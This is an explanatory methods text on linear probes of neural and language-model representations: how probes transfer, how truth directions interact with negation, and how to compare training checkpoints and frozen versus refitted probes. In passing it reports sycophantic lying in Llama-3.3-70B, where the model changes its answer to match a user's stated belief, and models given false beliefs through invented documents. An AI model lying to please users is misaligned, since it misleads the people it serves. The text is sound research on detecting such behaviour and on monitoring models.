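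Bernardi and colleagues introduced this measure for neural recordings in 2020, together with the parallelism score. The parallelism score is the cosine between two difference vectors, one for red items and one for blue. Each vector is the mean activation under r = +1 minus the mean under r = −1. With more than two colours, the score is the average cosine over pairs of colours.

A simple code shows how these measures relate to ordinary decoding. Let each activation have three entries:

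h = (r, s, a·rs).

The first holds the rule, the second holds the colour, and the third holds their product, with a strength a that is zero or positive.

| Rule | Colour | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| r = +1 | red (s = +1) | (1, 1, a) |
| r = −1 | red (s = +1) | (−1, 1, −a) |
| r = +1 | blue (s = −1) | (1, −1, −a) |
| r = −1 | blue (s = −1) | (−1, −1, a) |

For red items, changing the rule moves the activation by (2, 0, 2a). For blue items, it moves by (2, 0, −2a). The dot product of these differences is 4 − 4a², and each has a squared length of 4 + 4a², so the parallelism score is

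(4 − 4a²) / (4 + 4a²) = (1 − a²) / (1 + a²).

A probe trained on both colours can read the rule perfectly from the first entry for every value of a. A difference-of-means probe trained only on red items has weights proportional to (1, 0, a), because the first and third entries both follow the rule in those items. Its reading is r(1 + a²) on red items and r(1 − a²) on blue ones. On blue items, the probe therefore gives the correct rule if a is below 1, a reading of zero if a is 1, and the opposite rule if a is above 1.

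The next table adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every entry. The last three columns give accuracy in per cent.

| a | Parallelism score | Trained and tested on both colours | Trained and tested on red | Trained on red, tested on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 97.7 | 99.8 | 50.0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 97.7 | 100.0 | 0.4 |

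As a grows, the red-only probe becomes more accurate on red items and less accurate on blue ones. If its accuracy on blue items falls far below 50 per cent, the probe's direction still separates the rules on those items, but with the sign reversed.

The parallelism score and the transfer score can disagree when some entries are noisier than others. Suppose the third entry has half the noise of the first. A logistic probe gives the less noisy entry more weight, and for a = 0.5 its best weights are proportional to (1, 0, 2). On blue items its reading is r(1 − 2 × 0.5) = 0, so it performs at chance even though the parallelism score is still 0.6. A difference-of-means probe would transfer. An experimenter who reports failed transfer should therefore say how the probe was fitted.

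Transfer can also fail just because the threshold is in the wrong place, as it can with new cue wordings. If the activation were the single number r + 2s, the parallelism score and the AUROC on blue items would both be 1, but a threshold fitted on red items would put every blue item on the same side.

The parallelism score is also biased toward zero because noise in the four means lengthens both differences without making them more similar. Suppose each of 4,096 entries has a standard deviation of 1 within a cell and each cell has 100 examples. Noise then adds about 82 to the squared length of each difference. If the true squared length is also 82, a true score of 1 will be measured as about 0.5. To estimate the highest score possible with this noise, the experimenter can compute the cosine between two differences that both come from red items, using separate examples for each difference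 and the same number per cell.

### What a failed transfer shows

In the code above, the first entry carries only the rule for every value of a, yet transfer from red to blue fails once a reaches 1. So a single direction can read the rule for both colours even when transfer fails. Ying and colleagues make the same argument about truth in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as empirical or fictional truth, worked on the other four, but scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to match a user's stated belief. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a domain-general truth direction exists.

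A jointly trained probe can also succeed by adding up directions that are each specific to one condition. Suppose the rule moves activations along u for red items and along v for blue ones, with u and v at right angles. A probe with weights u + v then decodes the rule for both colours, even though they share no rule direction. In the code with a = 1, the rule moves red items along (1, 0, 1) and blue items along (1, 0, −1). These directions are at right angles, and their sum is (2, 0, 0), which lies along the supposedly general axis. With two colours, "one shared axis plus an interaction" and "a separate axis for each colour" can describe the same activations.

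Training the probe on red and blue items and testing it on green ones can distinguish the two descriptions. The probe should work if the colours share an axis, and perform at chance if green has its own orthogonal axis. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues was trained on examples from every dataset, so its success does not show whether sycophantic lying shares an axis with the other datasets or has its own. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence for a shared direction.

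### Why networks might mix variables

Separation makes generalisation easier, but a mixed code can let later layers use the same activations for more tasks. Fascianelli and colleagues measure this flexibility with shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of linear decoders over every way of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. The four combinations of rule and colour allow three such divisions, by rule, by colour and by their product rs. When a = 0, the four activations form a square, and a linear decoder can read the rule and the colour but not the product, so the average accuracy is (100 + 100 + 50)/3, or 83 per cent. Any larger value of a makes all three divisions readable in the absence of noise.

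A network can have some of both advantages. With the noise in the table above and a = 0.5, a decoder reads the product with 84 per cent accuracy, and the rule probe transfers from red to blue with 91 per cent accuracy.

The colour-or-shape task also forces some interaction. Let q = +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and let y = +1 for the answer "left" and −1 for "right". The correct answer is then

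y = (s + q + rs − rq) / 2,

which contains the product of rule and colour. Suppose a late layer stores r in one entry and 2y in another. Averaged over shapes, changing the rule moves red items by (2, 2) and blue items by (2, −2), so the parallelism score is 0, even though the rule has an entry of its own. The experimenter can repeat the test on red circles and blue squares, for which both rules give the same answer. Changing the rule then moves both kinds of item by (2, 0), and the score is 1. A score that is low on all items but high on these two suggests that the answer is responsible for the mixing.

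Individual neurons can respond to both rule and colour without lowering the parallelism score. If the code (r, s, 0) is rotated, every entry may respond to both variables, but the score stays at 1 because rotation preserves angles. Only the product term causes the failures in the table. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) found neurons that responded to several variables at once, including the positions of the player, the prey and the predator in a chase game. Such neurons are compatible with a code that generalises well.

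### Two monkeys with the same accuracy

Fascianelli and colleagues found both kinds of code in two monkeys doing the same task. On each trial, a cue signalled whether the monkey should stay with its previous choice of left or right, or shift to the other side. A vertical grey rectangle and a yellow square meant "stay", while a horizontal grey rectangle and a purple square meant "shift". A probe trained on the rectangles and tested on the squares therefore could not rely on having been trained on the same cues. The analysis used 205 prefrontal neurons from Monkey 1 and 188 from Monkey 2.

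The monkeys were equally accurate. In Monkey 1, a linear decoder could read the rule while the cue was on the screen, but its generalisation across conditions was at chance. Decoding of the cue's shape generalised best. In Monkey 2, decoding of the rule generalised best and decoding of the shape did not generalise. The rule became abstract in Monkey 1 after the cue disappeared, so results from a single time window would have been misleading for that animal. Measuring a network at only one layer could mislead in the same way.

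These geometric differences led the researchers to re-examine the monkeys' reaction times, which differed in a matching way. The finding is therefore not just an artifact of the decoder, but two animals are too few to show how common each strategy is. The researchers also combined the activity of neurons recorded on different trials into artificial trials, which discards any noise the neurons shared.

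They then trained recurrent networks on the task and stopped each one when it reached a set level of performance. Networks that reached that level quickly resembled Monkey 1, and slower learners resembled Monkey 2. Networks that trained longer represented the rule more separately, though the experiment does not establish that longer training was the cause.

### Training on several tasks

Learning many tasks may lead a network to represent variables separately. If each task depends on a different combination of the same few variables, simple readouts from a layer that keeps those variables apart can solve all the tasks. Johnston and Fusi reported in 2023 that networks trained on many classification tasks develop representations that generalise across conditions. Flesch and colleagues found orthogonal task surfaces under rich learning, which also supports this idea, although networks solved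 the same tasks without them under lazy learning.

The similarity of the tasks also matters. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) taught 54 people to predict whether a seed would grow. The answer depended on amounts of sun and water for one seed, and on the seed's position on a screen for another. Half the participants learned two tasks with the same underlying structure, and the other half learned two with different structures. The same-structure group was less accurate during training (60 per cent against 67), although the researchers had expected the shared structure to help.

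Brain recordings suggested interference in the same-structure group. Matching stimuli from the two tasks produced similar activity at first, but with practice the correlation shifted towards negative. Neural networks also needed more training to make the representations of similar tasks orthogonal. The brain data are weaker evidence for separation in the sense used here, because a negative correlation means that matching stimuli produced less similar activity than non-matching ones. If the codes were orthogonal, the similarity in activity between tasks would not depend on how well the stimuli matched.

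Neural activity can also continue to represent an old rule after an animal learns a new one. In *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex*, rats learned a non-match rule and then a rule based on odour identity. Their neural activity still distinguished match from non-match trials, while activity in rats that had learned only the second rule did not. Only a small fraction of neurons encoded both rules. If no neuron did, the two rules' activity patterns would be exactly orthogonal, because no neuron would have a nonzero entry in both.

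Hummos, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts*, studied contexts that were not signaled by a cue. Their network predicted the next number in a stream drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean switched between 0.2 and 0.8 every 15 to 50 numbers. Two extra units, which adapted much faster than the network's weights, developed different activity in each context.

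Part of this separation comes from the network's design, which places the two units outside the main recurrent network. The units influence that network by multiplication, which can mix context with input again. The context is also correlated with the input. Guessing the higher-mean context whenever the latest number exceeds 0.5 would be right 84 per cent of the time, so a probe for context could succeed by reading that number. A test of separation would compare the two contexts after similar sequences of numbers.

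Dedicated units may hold a variable other than the intended one. In a second task, the network predicted events in short stories that each followed one of two hidden patterns. The units tracked the pattern when it stayed the same for many stories, but when it alternated on every story, they tracked a random event that happened to show a weak regularity.

### Instruction-following in language models

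Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a language model will obey an instruction. This variable differs from r, which specifies the rule in force. They used five types of instruction, such as including certain keywords or ending with a given sentence, and combined each type with the same 100 writing tasks.

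They trained linear probes on four models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. They tested the probes on unseen tasks and, separately, on an unseen type of instruction. The table gives the AUROC for activations at the end of the prompt, before the model responds.

| Model | Unseen tasks | Unseen instruction types |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat-7B | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2-chat-13B | 0.83 | 0.56 |
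| Mistral-7B-inst-v0.3 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini-128k | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Heo and colleagues conclude that the direction generalises across tasks but that no single direction covers all types of instruction. Training on more types did not help, and even with 25 types and 20 tasks for each, the probes failed on the types left out. This is stronger evidence against a shared direction than a probe's failure to transfer between two conditions, because these probes had many types from which to learn a common feature.

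The good scores on unseen tasks could also come from a probe that detects the type of instruction and predicts that type's usual success rate. The test appears to pool all five types, and some are easier than others. Phi-3, for example, followed every instruction about keyword frequency. If the five success rates were 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent, a probe that detected only the type would score an AUROC of 0.83 on unseen tasks but have no basis for predicting success on an unseen type. This is close to the pattern in the table. Calculating the AUROC on unseen tasks separately for each type would show whether the probe detects anything more.

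### Truth directions and the word "not"

Language models also offer a natural version of the code (r, s, a·rs). Researchers have trained many probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, and early probes often failed when a statement contained the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

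h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the mean for statements of the same topic and form. The direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P reverses when the statement is negated. Truth plays the part of r and negation the part of s. If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, a is the length of t_P divided by the length of t_G.

Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions, t_G and t_P, to layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using statements on six topics and their negations. On topics left out of the fitting, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUROC of t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated statements because it learns a mixture of the two directions.

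In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

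The relative size of the two directions explains the change. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and t_G about 0.1. If they are orthogonal, a² is 3.8 and the parallelism score is (1 − 3.8)/(1 + 3.8) = −0.58, so the probe should reverse. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, which gives a score of 0. In later layers, t_G dominated. The two-dimensional picture from Bürger and colleagues seems to describe a transition partway through the network.

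Poulis and colleagues take the early result to mean that the probes capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. That cannot be the whole explanation, because all the training statements were affirmative and the probes still separated true from false. The probes more likely capture whether the city and the country belong together. "Paris" and "France" belong together in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. This association equals τp, the quantity that t_P carries. The network has to combine it with whether the sentence is negated to determine whether the sentence is true.

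Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had already proposed close association as a possible explanation. In LLaMA-2-13B, they found that the axes for statements about cities and for their negations pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then became perpendicular, and finally aligned. This sequence is expected if *a* falls from above 1 to below 1. Increasing the model's size had a similar effect. Statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated along opposite directions in the 13B model but along a common direction in the 70B model.

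A related confound is the probability that the larger model assigns to a statement. Its correlation with truth was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. Training on statements together with their opposites made probes generalise better, because a feature that predicts truth in one half of the data and falsehood in the other is no longer useful.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the outcome depends on the model's capability. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones for six topics. The probes generalised on none in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the study counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success and examined only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong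 in the instruction-tuned version. A later layer might have given a better result, so the comparison does not separate the effect of capability from the effect of layer choice.

Learning to predict text could lead a model to form a general truth direction. In the toy setting of Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, statements tend to appear alongside others with the same truth value, so distinguishing true from false helps the network predict what comes next. This favours a direction that works across topics, but does not guarantee that it works in every format. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended in a lie, and suggests that broader transfer between formats may be harder.

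Prompts can also change the direction. Poulis and colleagues compared presenting a statement alone with asking the model whether it was correct. In the early and middle layers, probes trained on simple facts with the question were almost orthogonal to those trained without it. But on simple statements and their negations, adding the question sharply reduced the accuracy of the probes trained without it only in certain layers, so the angle between the probes overstated the change.

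Poulis and colleagues found a clearer failure in their counting tasks. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the truth of those statements was readable along a direction that the two-city probe had missed. They suggest that the model can check two cities by comparing two facts but has to count when there are five. The five-city statements are also longer, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out length as a cause.

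## Comparing readability between training checkpoints

The tests so far use one trained network, so they cannot show that training produced the rule's direction. To check this, the experimenter repeats the measurements on a network with random weights and on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. In 2021, Liu and colleagues did this for RoBERTa, a language model, and found that probes could read linguistic properties earlier in pretraining than they could read facts. Several groups now publish checkpoints of their language models, so outsiders can make these comparisons without training their own.

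### Fixing the measurement in advance

A change in score between two checkpoints is evidence about training only if the network is the only thing that changed. The experimenter therefore fixes the details of the test before looking at any results.

1. Fix the examples, layer, position, type of probe and score, and use the same training and test examples at every checkpoint.
2. Measure several networks that have the same architecture and random weights.
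3. Measure every checkpoint.
4. Repeat the measurements on networks trained from other random seeds.
5. Work out the smallest change that the measurement could detect.

For a ridge probe, it is better to choose the penalty λ by the same procedure at each checkpoint, such as cross-validation within the training examples, than to use the same λ throughout. Ridge regression divides each covariance by the variance plus λ/n. If activations double in length during training, their variance quadruples, so the same λ becomes a quarter as large relative to the variance and shrinks the probe's weights less.

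Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. Each prompt contained six items paired with one-word labels, followed by distracting words and a request for one item's label. A probe on a fixed middle layer had to identify that label among 25 possible words. Guessing among all 25 words would be right 4 per cent of the time, and guessing among the six labels in the prompt 17 per cent, so they used 17 per cent as the baseline. Probe accuracy rose above the baseline in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but ended close to it in two smaller models.

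An older set of results was discarded because it used the layer with the best test accuracy at each checkpoint. Choosing the best layer inflates low scores more than high ones. If all 24 layers of an early checkpoint are at chance (50 per cent) and the test set has 400 examples, each layer's accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the best of 24 independent layers would average about 55 per cent. Layers are not independent, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it would still make the rule seem readable too early. Using a fixed layer can also mislead. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the gap between the best layer and the final one grew to 32 percentage points during training, so the final layer alone would have understated the improvement. Plotting the accuracy of every layer shows both effects.

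Ravulapalli and Chadha also left out one model because some of its published checkpoints had duplicate weights. Comparing the checkpoint files takes minutes and prevents an experimenter from mistaking duplicate weights for a plateau.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose at every step across seven checkpoints (p = 0.0004). This p-value is the probability that the accuracies would consistently rise or consistently fall if all 5,040 possible orders were equally likely. But neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so random drift alone often produces a trend. Networks trained from other seeds would provide independent evidence.

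### The untrained baseline

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) studied SynFlowNet, a network that builds molecules through a sequence of chemical reactions and was rewarded in training for drug-likeness. The paper used linear probes to predict eleven chemical properties from the network's activations for 32,054 molecules. The probe for drug-likeness explained 58.6% of the variance. Probes trained on random labels scored at chance, so memorisation did not explain the result.

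A S and colleagues then gave the same architecture random weights and repeated the measurements. The drug-likeness probe scored 0.581. Every property was within 0.036 of its score in the trained network, and molecular size was slightly easier to read without training. Yet only the trained network can generate molecules with high rewards, so they conclude that their probes are insensitive to what training accomplished. Training explains very little of the scores, although they tested only one random initialisation, so the spread they report, 0.016, comes from the probes and not from differences between random networks.

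Random networks do this well because they scramble their inputs without destroying much information. Suppose a layer computes h = Wx, where W is a random matrix with at least as many rows as columns. There is almost always a matrix W⁺ that undoes the multiplication, so x = W⁺h. If a direction v reads the rule from the input, then

v·x = v·(W⁺h) = ((W⁺)ᵀv)·h,

and a linear probe can read the rule from h just as well.

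A nonlinear layer can even make new properties readable. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If r and s are each +1 or −1, no linear probe can read their product from the two numbers, but

rs = ReLU(r + s) + ReLU(−r − s) − 1.

A random layer is unlikely to contain exactly these two units, but a probe can combine many random units to build the same function. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that, in theory, almost any smooth function of the input can be read linearly from a wide enough random layer. The pretrained networks it tested fell between a random feature map and a tidy low-dimensional code. Training had added structure aligned with the underlying variables but had not replaced the rich mixture of other features.

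The tests of separation need an untrained baseline too. If the cue and the colour enter the colour-or-shape network through different input entries, a random linear layer turns them into h = ru + sv, where u and v are fixed vectors. Changing the rule moves red and blue items by the same vector, 2u, so the parallelism score is 1 before training. A high score in the trained network might then show only that training preserved the separation.

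A property's score in the trained network does not reliably show how much training contributed. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) probed eight language models for two properties of geometric constraints. One property scored between 0.678 and 0.720, and training accounted for 0.174 to 0.220 of that. The other scored slightly higher, between 0.718 and 0.739, but training added only 0.041 to 0.051. An experimenter who looked only at the trained models would have wrongly taken the second property as the stronger evidence of learning.

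### When accuracy reaches its ceiling

If the baseline is low, accuracy may rise so quickly that it doesn't show changes during most of training. Wilam tracked OpenCoder-1.5B through pretraining with probes that distinguished a Python construct from other uses of the same word. The table gives medians over 164 constructs.

| Text seen in training | Accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.653 | 3.2 |
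| 4.19 billion tokens | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| 84 billion tokens | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| 2.03 trillion tokens | 0.999 | 14.8 |

Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came before the first saved checkpoint, at step 1,000 (0.2 per cent of the way through pretraining), so these data cannot show whether it took 50 steps or 900. An experimenter who controls the training run can avoid this problem by saving checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A harder test, telling a `for` loop from a `for` inside a list comprehension, did not help to date the improvement, because accuracy on distinctions of that kind was also about 0.999 from the first checkpoint.

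The margin kept changing after accuracy had stopped changing. It rose between 4.19 and 84 billion tokens for 128 of the 164 constructs, then fell by the end of training for 149. Wilam gives the margin in the probe's units, so a change in the scale of the activations or of the probe's weights could contribute to the fall. The fall therefore does not establish that the constructs became harder to read.

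In Wilam's measurements of individual neurons, the total response to a construct shrank during pretraining for 148 of 169 constructs. The neurons' ordinary variation also shrank, and when Wilam divided the response by it, the result grew for 144 of those constructs. Because the choice of unit can reverse the conclusion, researchers should report a margin both in raw units and relative to the spread of the readings.

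### Measuring the noise

Wilam's two versions of the prompts place the same basic forms in different surroundings. At a single checkpoint, any disagreement between the two versions must come from the prompts, because the network is the same. The disagreement can therefore serve as a unit for measuring change. For two sets of neuron readings whose cosine is cos, Wilam defines the distance as

d = √(2(1 − cos)).

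This is the straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1. The two versions of the prompts had a median cosine of 0.986, which gives d = 0.17, or one unit. If the readings at two checkpoints had a cosine of 0.90, they would be 0.45 apart, or about 2.7 units. The median change over 1,000 steps was 8.56 units at the first checkpoint and 3.56 units after 84 billion tokens. These changes exceed the noise, so the spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely Wilam can date them. The exception was the construct `None`, which changed by less than one unit between two pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, too little to tell on which side of the gap a change happened.

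The same reasoning applies to a probe's accuracy. Suppose each score has a standard error of 0.01. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard error of 0.014, and must reach about 0.028 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If accuracy rises by 0.005 per checkpoint, six checkpoints pass before the experimenter can detect the rise. Using more test examples would date the onset more precisely, but saving twice as many checkpoints would not. Comparing the two checkpoints example by example would also help, because they share a test set and some of the error cancels.

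A noise unit measures only the variation caused by differences between the two sets of prompts. Wilam's two sets shared their basic forms, so intervals based on the disagreement between the sets were too narrow, and Wilam resampled the forms to get wider ones. In the colour-or-shape task, the two sets should therefore have different cue wordings as well as different items.

Neither set measures variation between training runs. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, trained five networks for each of three image tasks. In one task, a measure of how closely the activations aligned with the variable of interest rose by an average of 0.0073, but the standard deviation of that rise across the five networks was 0.0053, so a single network could easily have shown almost no change.

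The spacing of checkpoints also affects comparisons between early and late training. OpenCoder's later checkpoints are between 5,000 and 91,000 steps apart, so neighbouring ones differ more just because more training separates them. Wilam (2026) therefore compared checkpoints at fixed distances in *Representational drift in a code model*, measuring the share of a construct's most responsive neurons that dropped out of that group, beyond what noise would cause. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, this share fell from 0.40 after 84 billion tokens to 0.30 near the end of training.

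Wilam had predicted that these groups of neurons would settle, but none of the 169 did. To test whether the method could detect settling, Wilam added artificial cases to the measured data. The method detected over 99 per cent of abrupt settlings placed between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and nearly all gradual ones up to 500 billion. It missed every gradual settling that began at 1 trillion tokens or later. The negative result therefore rules out abrupt settling for most of pretraining, but does not rule out slow settling near the end. An experimenter looking for when a rule first appears can test their detection method in the same way, by adding an artificial rise to a flat series of scores.

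### Dating the onset

The step at which a rule becomes readable depends on the threshold, just as the layer does. Suppose accuracy is 0.53 at step 1,000, 0.61 at step 2,000, 0.72 at step 4,000, 0.84 at step 8,000 and 0.93 at step 16,000. The rule first counts as readable at step 2,000 if the threshold is 0.6, and at step 16,000 if it is 0.9. Both steps are upper limits, because accuracy may have crossed the threshold at any point after the previous checkpoint.

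Using the same accuracy threshold for every variable favours those with a high baseline. If colour can be read with 78 per cent accuracy from random weights and the rule with 50 per cent, colour will probably cross 80 per cent first, even if training hardly improves it. One alternative is to record when each variable's accuracy reaches the halfway point between its untrained and final scores. If the rule ends at 96 per cent and colour at 98, those halfway points are 73 and 88 per cent. Any claim that one variable became readable before another should hold for several thresholds.

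The score is also likely to cross the threshold by chance when there are many checkpoints. With a 5 per cent false positive rate, 35 checkpoints of a network that never learns the rule would produce 1.75 crossings on average. Requiring the score to stay above the threshold at the next few checkpoints removes most of these crossings.

### Refitted and frozen probes

All the probes described so far in this section were refitted, meaning the experimenter trained a new one at each checkpoint. A refitted probe shows whether the rule is readable at that checkpoint, but its accuracy can stay at 100 per cent even if the rule moves to a different direction. A frozen probe, which the experimenter fits at one checkpoint and applies unchanged to others, shows whether the rule is still readable along the original direction.

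Consider a layer with two entries that holds the rule r and the colour s, each +1 or −1. As training proceeds, the activations rotate by an angle θ:

h = r(cos θ, sin θ) + s(−sin θ, cos θ).

The rule's direction is (cos θ, sin θ), and a probe refitted at any angle finds it and reads r perfectly. A probe frozen at θ = 0 has weights (1, 0), so its reading is

r cos θ − s sin θ.

| θ | Frozen probe's reading | Refitted accuracy | Frozen accuracy | Frozen AUROC |
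|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | r | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87r − 0.50s | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71r − 0.71s | 100% | 75% | 0.875 |
| 60° | 0.50r − 0.87s | 100% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 90° | −s | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The frozen probe is still accurate at 30°. At 45°, its reading is zero for half the examples, and the table assumes that it guesses on those. Beyond 45°, its answer depends only on colour, and at 90° it detects colour perfectly. Someone using it to monitor the rule would still see confident readings, but they would be measuring colour instead.

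If the network had stopped representing the rule instead of rotating it, both the frozen probe and the refitted one would fall to chance, so the experimenter needs both to tell these cases apart. Applying a probe fitted at the final checkpoint to earlier ones also shows when the rule first appeared on its final direction. These comparisons don't work between networks trained from different seeds, because the order of their neurons is arbitrary.

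A probe trained at one checkpoint and then frozen can fail at a later one even if the network still represents the rule along the same direction. In the two-channel brain recording from Haufe and colleagues, the weights (1, −1) cancel a disturbance that is equally strong in both channels. If the disturbance later became twice as strong in the first channel, these weights would no longer cancel it, even though the signal still affected only the first channel. The difference between class means would stay the same, so comparing it across the two checkpoints would show that the signal's pattern had not changed.

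In OpenCoder, the neurons that respond to a construct change far more than its readability does. Among the constructs for which Wilam reports this, only 14 per cent of the most responsive neurons at 84 billion tokens were still in that group at the end of pretraining, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. The probe's accuracy stayed above 0.99 throughout. The change in neurons does not prove that the construct's direction moved, because the probe read the residual stream, and different neurons can add the same vector to it. A frozen probe on the residual stream would show whether it did.

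### Frozen probes after fine-tuning

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, gave language models false beliefs by training them on invented documents, some of which mentioned organisations that do not exist. One method trained the finished assistant directly. The other, called grafting, trained the model the assistant was made from and then added the resulting change in weights to the assistant. The researchers fitted truth probes to the unmodified assistant and applied them, without refitting, to the altered ones. The table gives the probes' AUROC for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four trained behaviours.

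| What the frozen probe had to separate | Unmodified | Grafted | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.899 |
| The same, after further supervised training | | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Real entities and invented ones | 0.844 | 0.753 | 0.649 |
| The same, after further supervised training | | 0.912 | 0.907 |

The probes became less accurate on both kinds of test, especially in the directly trained models. When asked in words, these models gave made-up entities about a 60 per cent chance of being real, up from 6 per cent in the unmodified model. The probe may have separated entities less well because the model's beliefs about them had changed. Changed beliefs are less likely to explain the drop on ordinary statements about cities or translations, where the direction may have moved or the probe's reading may have become noisier. Refitting the probe on each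 altered model would help distinguish these possibilities.

Further supervised training then raised the entity score above the unmodified model's, so a frozen probe's score can recover after a drop. In Llama-3.3-70B, the entity score hardly changed, falling from 0.843 to 0.829 with grafting and to 0.819 with direct training. Researchers therefore have to measure separately for each model how long a frozen probe remains usable.

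Ravulapalli and Chadha also report that the results of frozen and refitted probes diverged during language models' post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

### Fixed random directions

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk tried a measurement that involves no fitting to the variable. They drew 256 random directions and kept them fixed while a network trained. The variable was each example's difficulty, measured by the fully trained network's error on it. The table gives the squared correlation with difficulty before and after training, averaged over five networks.

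| Task | Fixed random directions | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the orientation of surfaces | 0.018 → 0.026 | 0.093 → 0.187 |
| Classifying images | 0.0019 → 0.0023 | 0.011 → 0.189 |
| Filling in missing parts of images | 0.0007 → 0.0048 | 0.062 → 0.201 |

In classification, the refitted probe's score for difficulty rose about seventeenfold during training, from 0.011 to 0.189, while the score for random directions barely changed, from 0.0019 to 0.0023. A fall in the share of variance along the directions that carry the signal can explain this. If a variable lies along one principal component that holds a share q of the total variance, the squared correlation for a random direction averages roughly q times that of the component. Dividing the random directions' score by the probe's score therefore suggests that the readable signal for difficulty lay along directions with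 about 17 per cent of the variance at the start of training and about 1 per cent at the end.

Random directions show whether the variable accounts for more of the activations' overall variation. They cannot show whether the variable is still represented along the same direction, because they were not fitted to it at any checkpoint, so they do not replace a frozen probe.

### Comparing different training runs

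When two networks learn at different speeds, the experimenter can compare them after equal numbers of steps or at equal task accuracy. Suppose network A answers 90 per cent of questions correctly at step 2,000, when a probe reads the rule with 95 per cent accuracy. Network B reaches 90 per cent only at step 10,000. A probe reads the rule from B with 70 per cent accuracy at step 2,000 and 97 per cent at step 10,000. The rule is more readable in A at equal steps, but only because B has not yet learned the task. At equal task accuracy, B's rule is slightly more readable, but B has had five times as much training, which may have improved the representation without improving the answers. Reporting both comparisons lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on which one is used. The experimenter should measure task accuracy on red squares and blue circles, the items on which the two rules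 disagree.

An experimenter needs a further control to attribute a change to one stage of training. In a late branch of OpenCoder's training, the most responsive neurons changed more slowly for all 169 constructs. The learning rate began to fall and the mixture of training data changed at the start of that branch, so Wilam could not attribute the slowing to either. Similarly, if the rule becomes more readable after fine-tuning on the colour-or-shape task, any additional training might have had the same effect. The experimenter can check by fine-tuning a second copy of the same checkpoint, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate, on examples that use the same items and cues but pair the cues with the rules at random.

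## Whether a rule becomes readable before the network follows it

Checkpoints can show when a rule becomes readable, but the network may start following it earlier or later. In ordinary training, readability and accuracy often rise together, so it is hard to tell which came first. The order is easier to see in grokking, where a network fits its training data almost perfectly, stays near chance on new examples for thousands of steps, and then quickly learns to answer them. Power and colleagues first described this in 2022, in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

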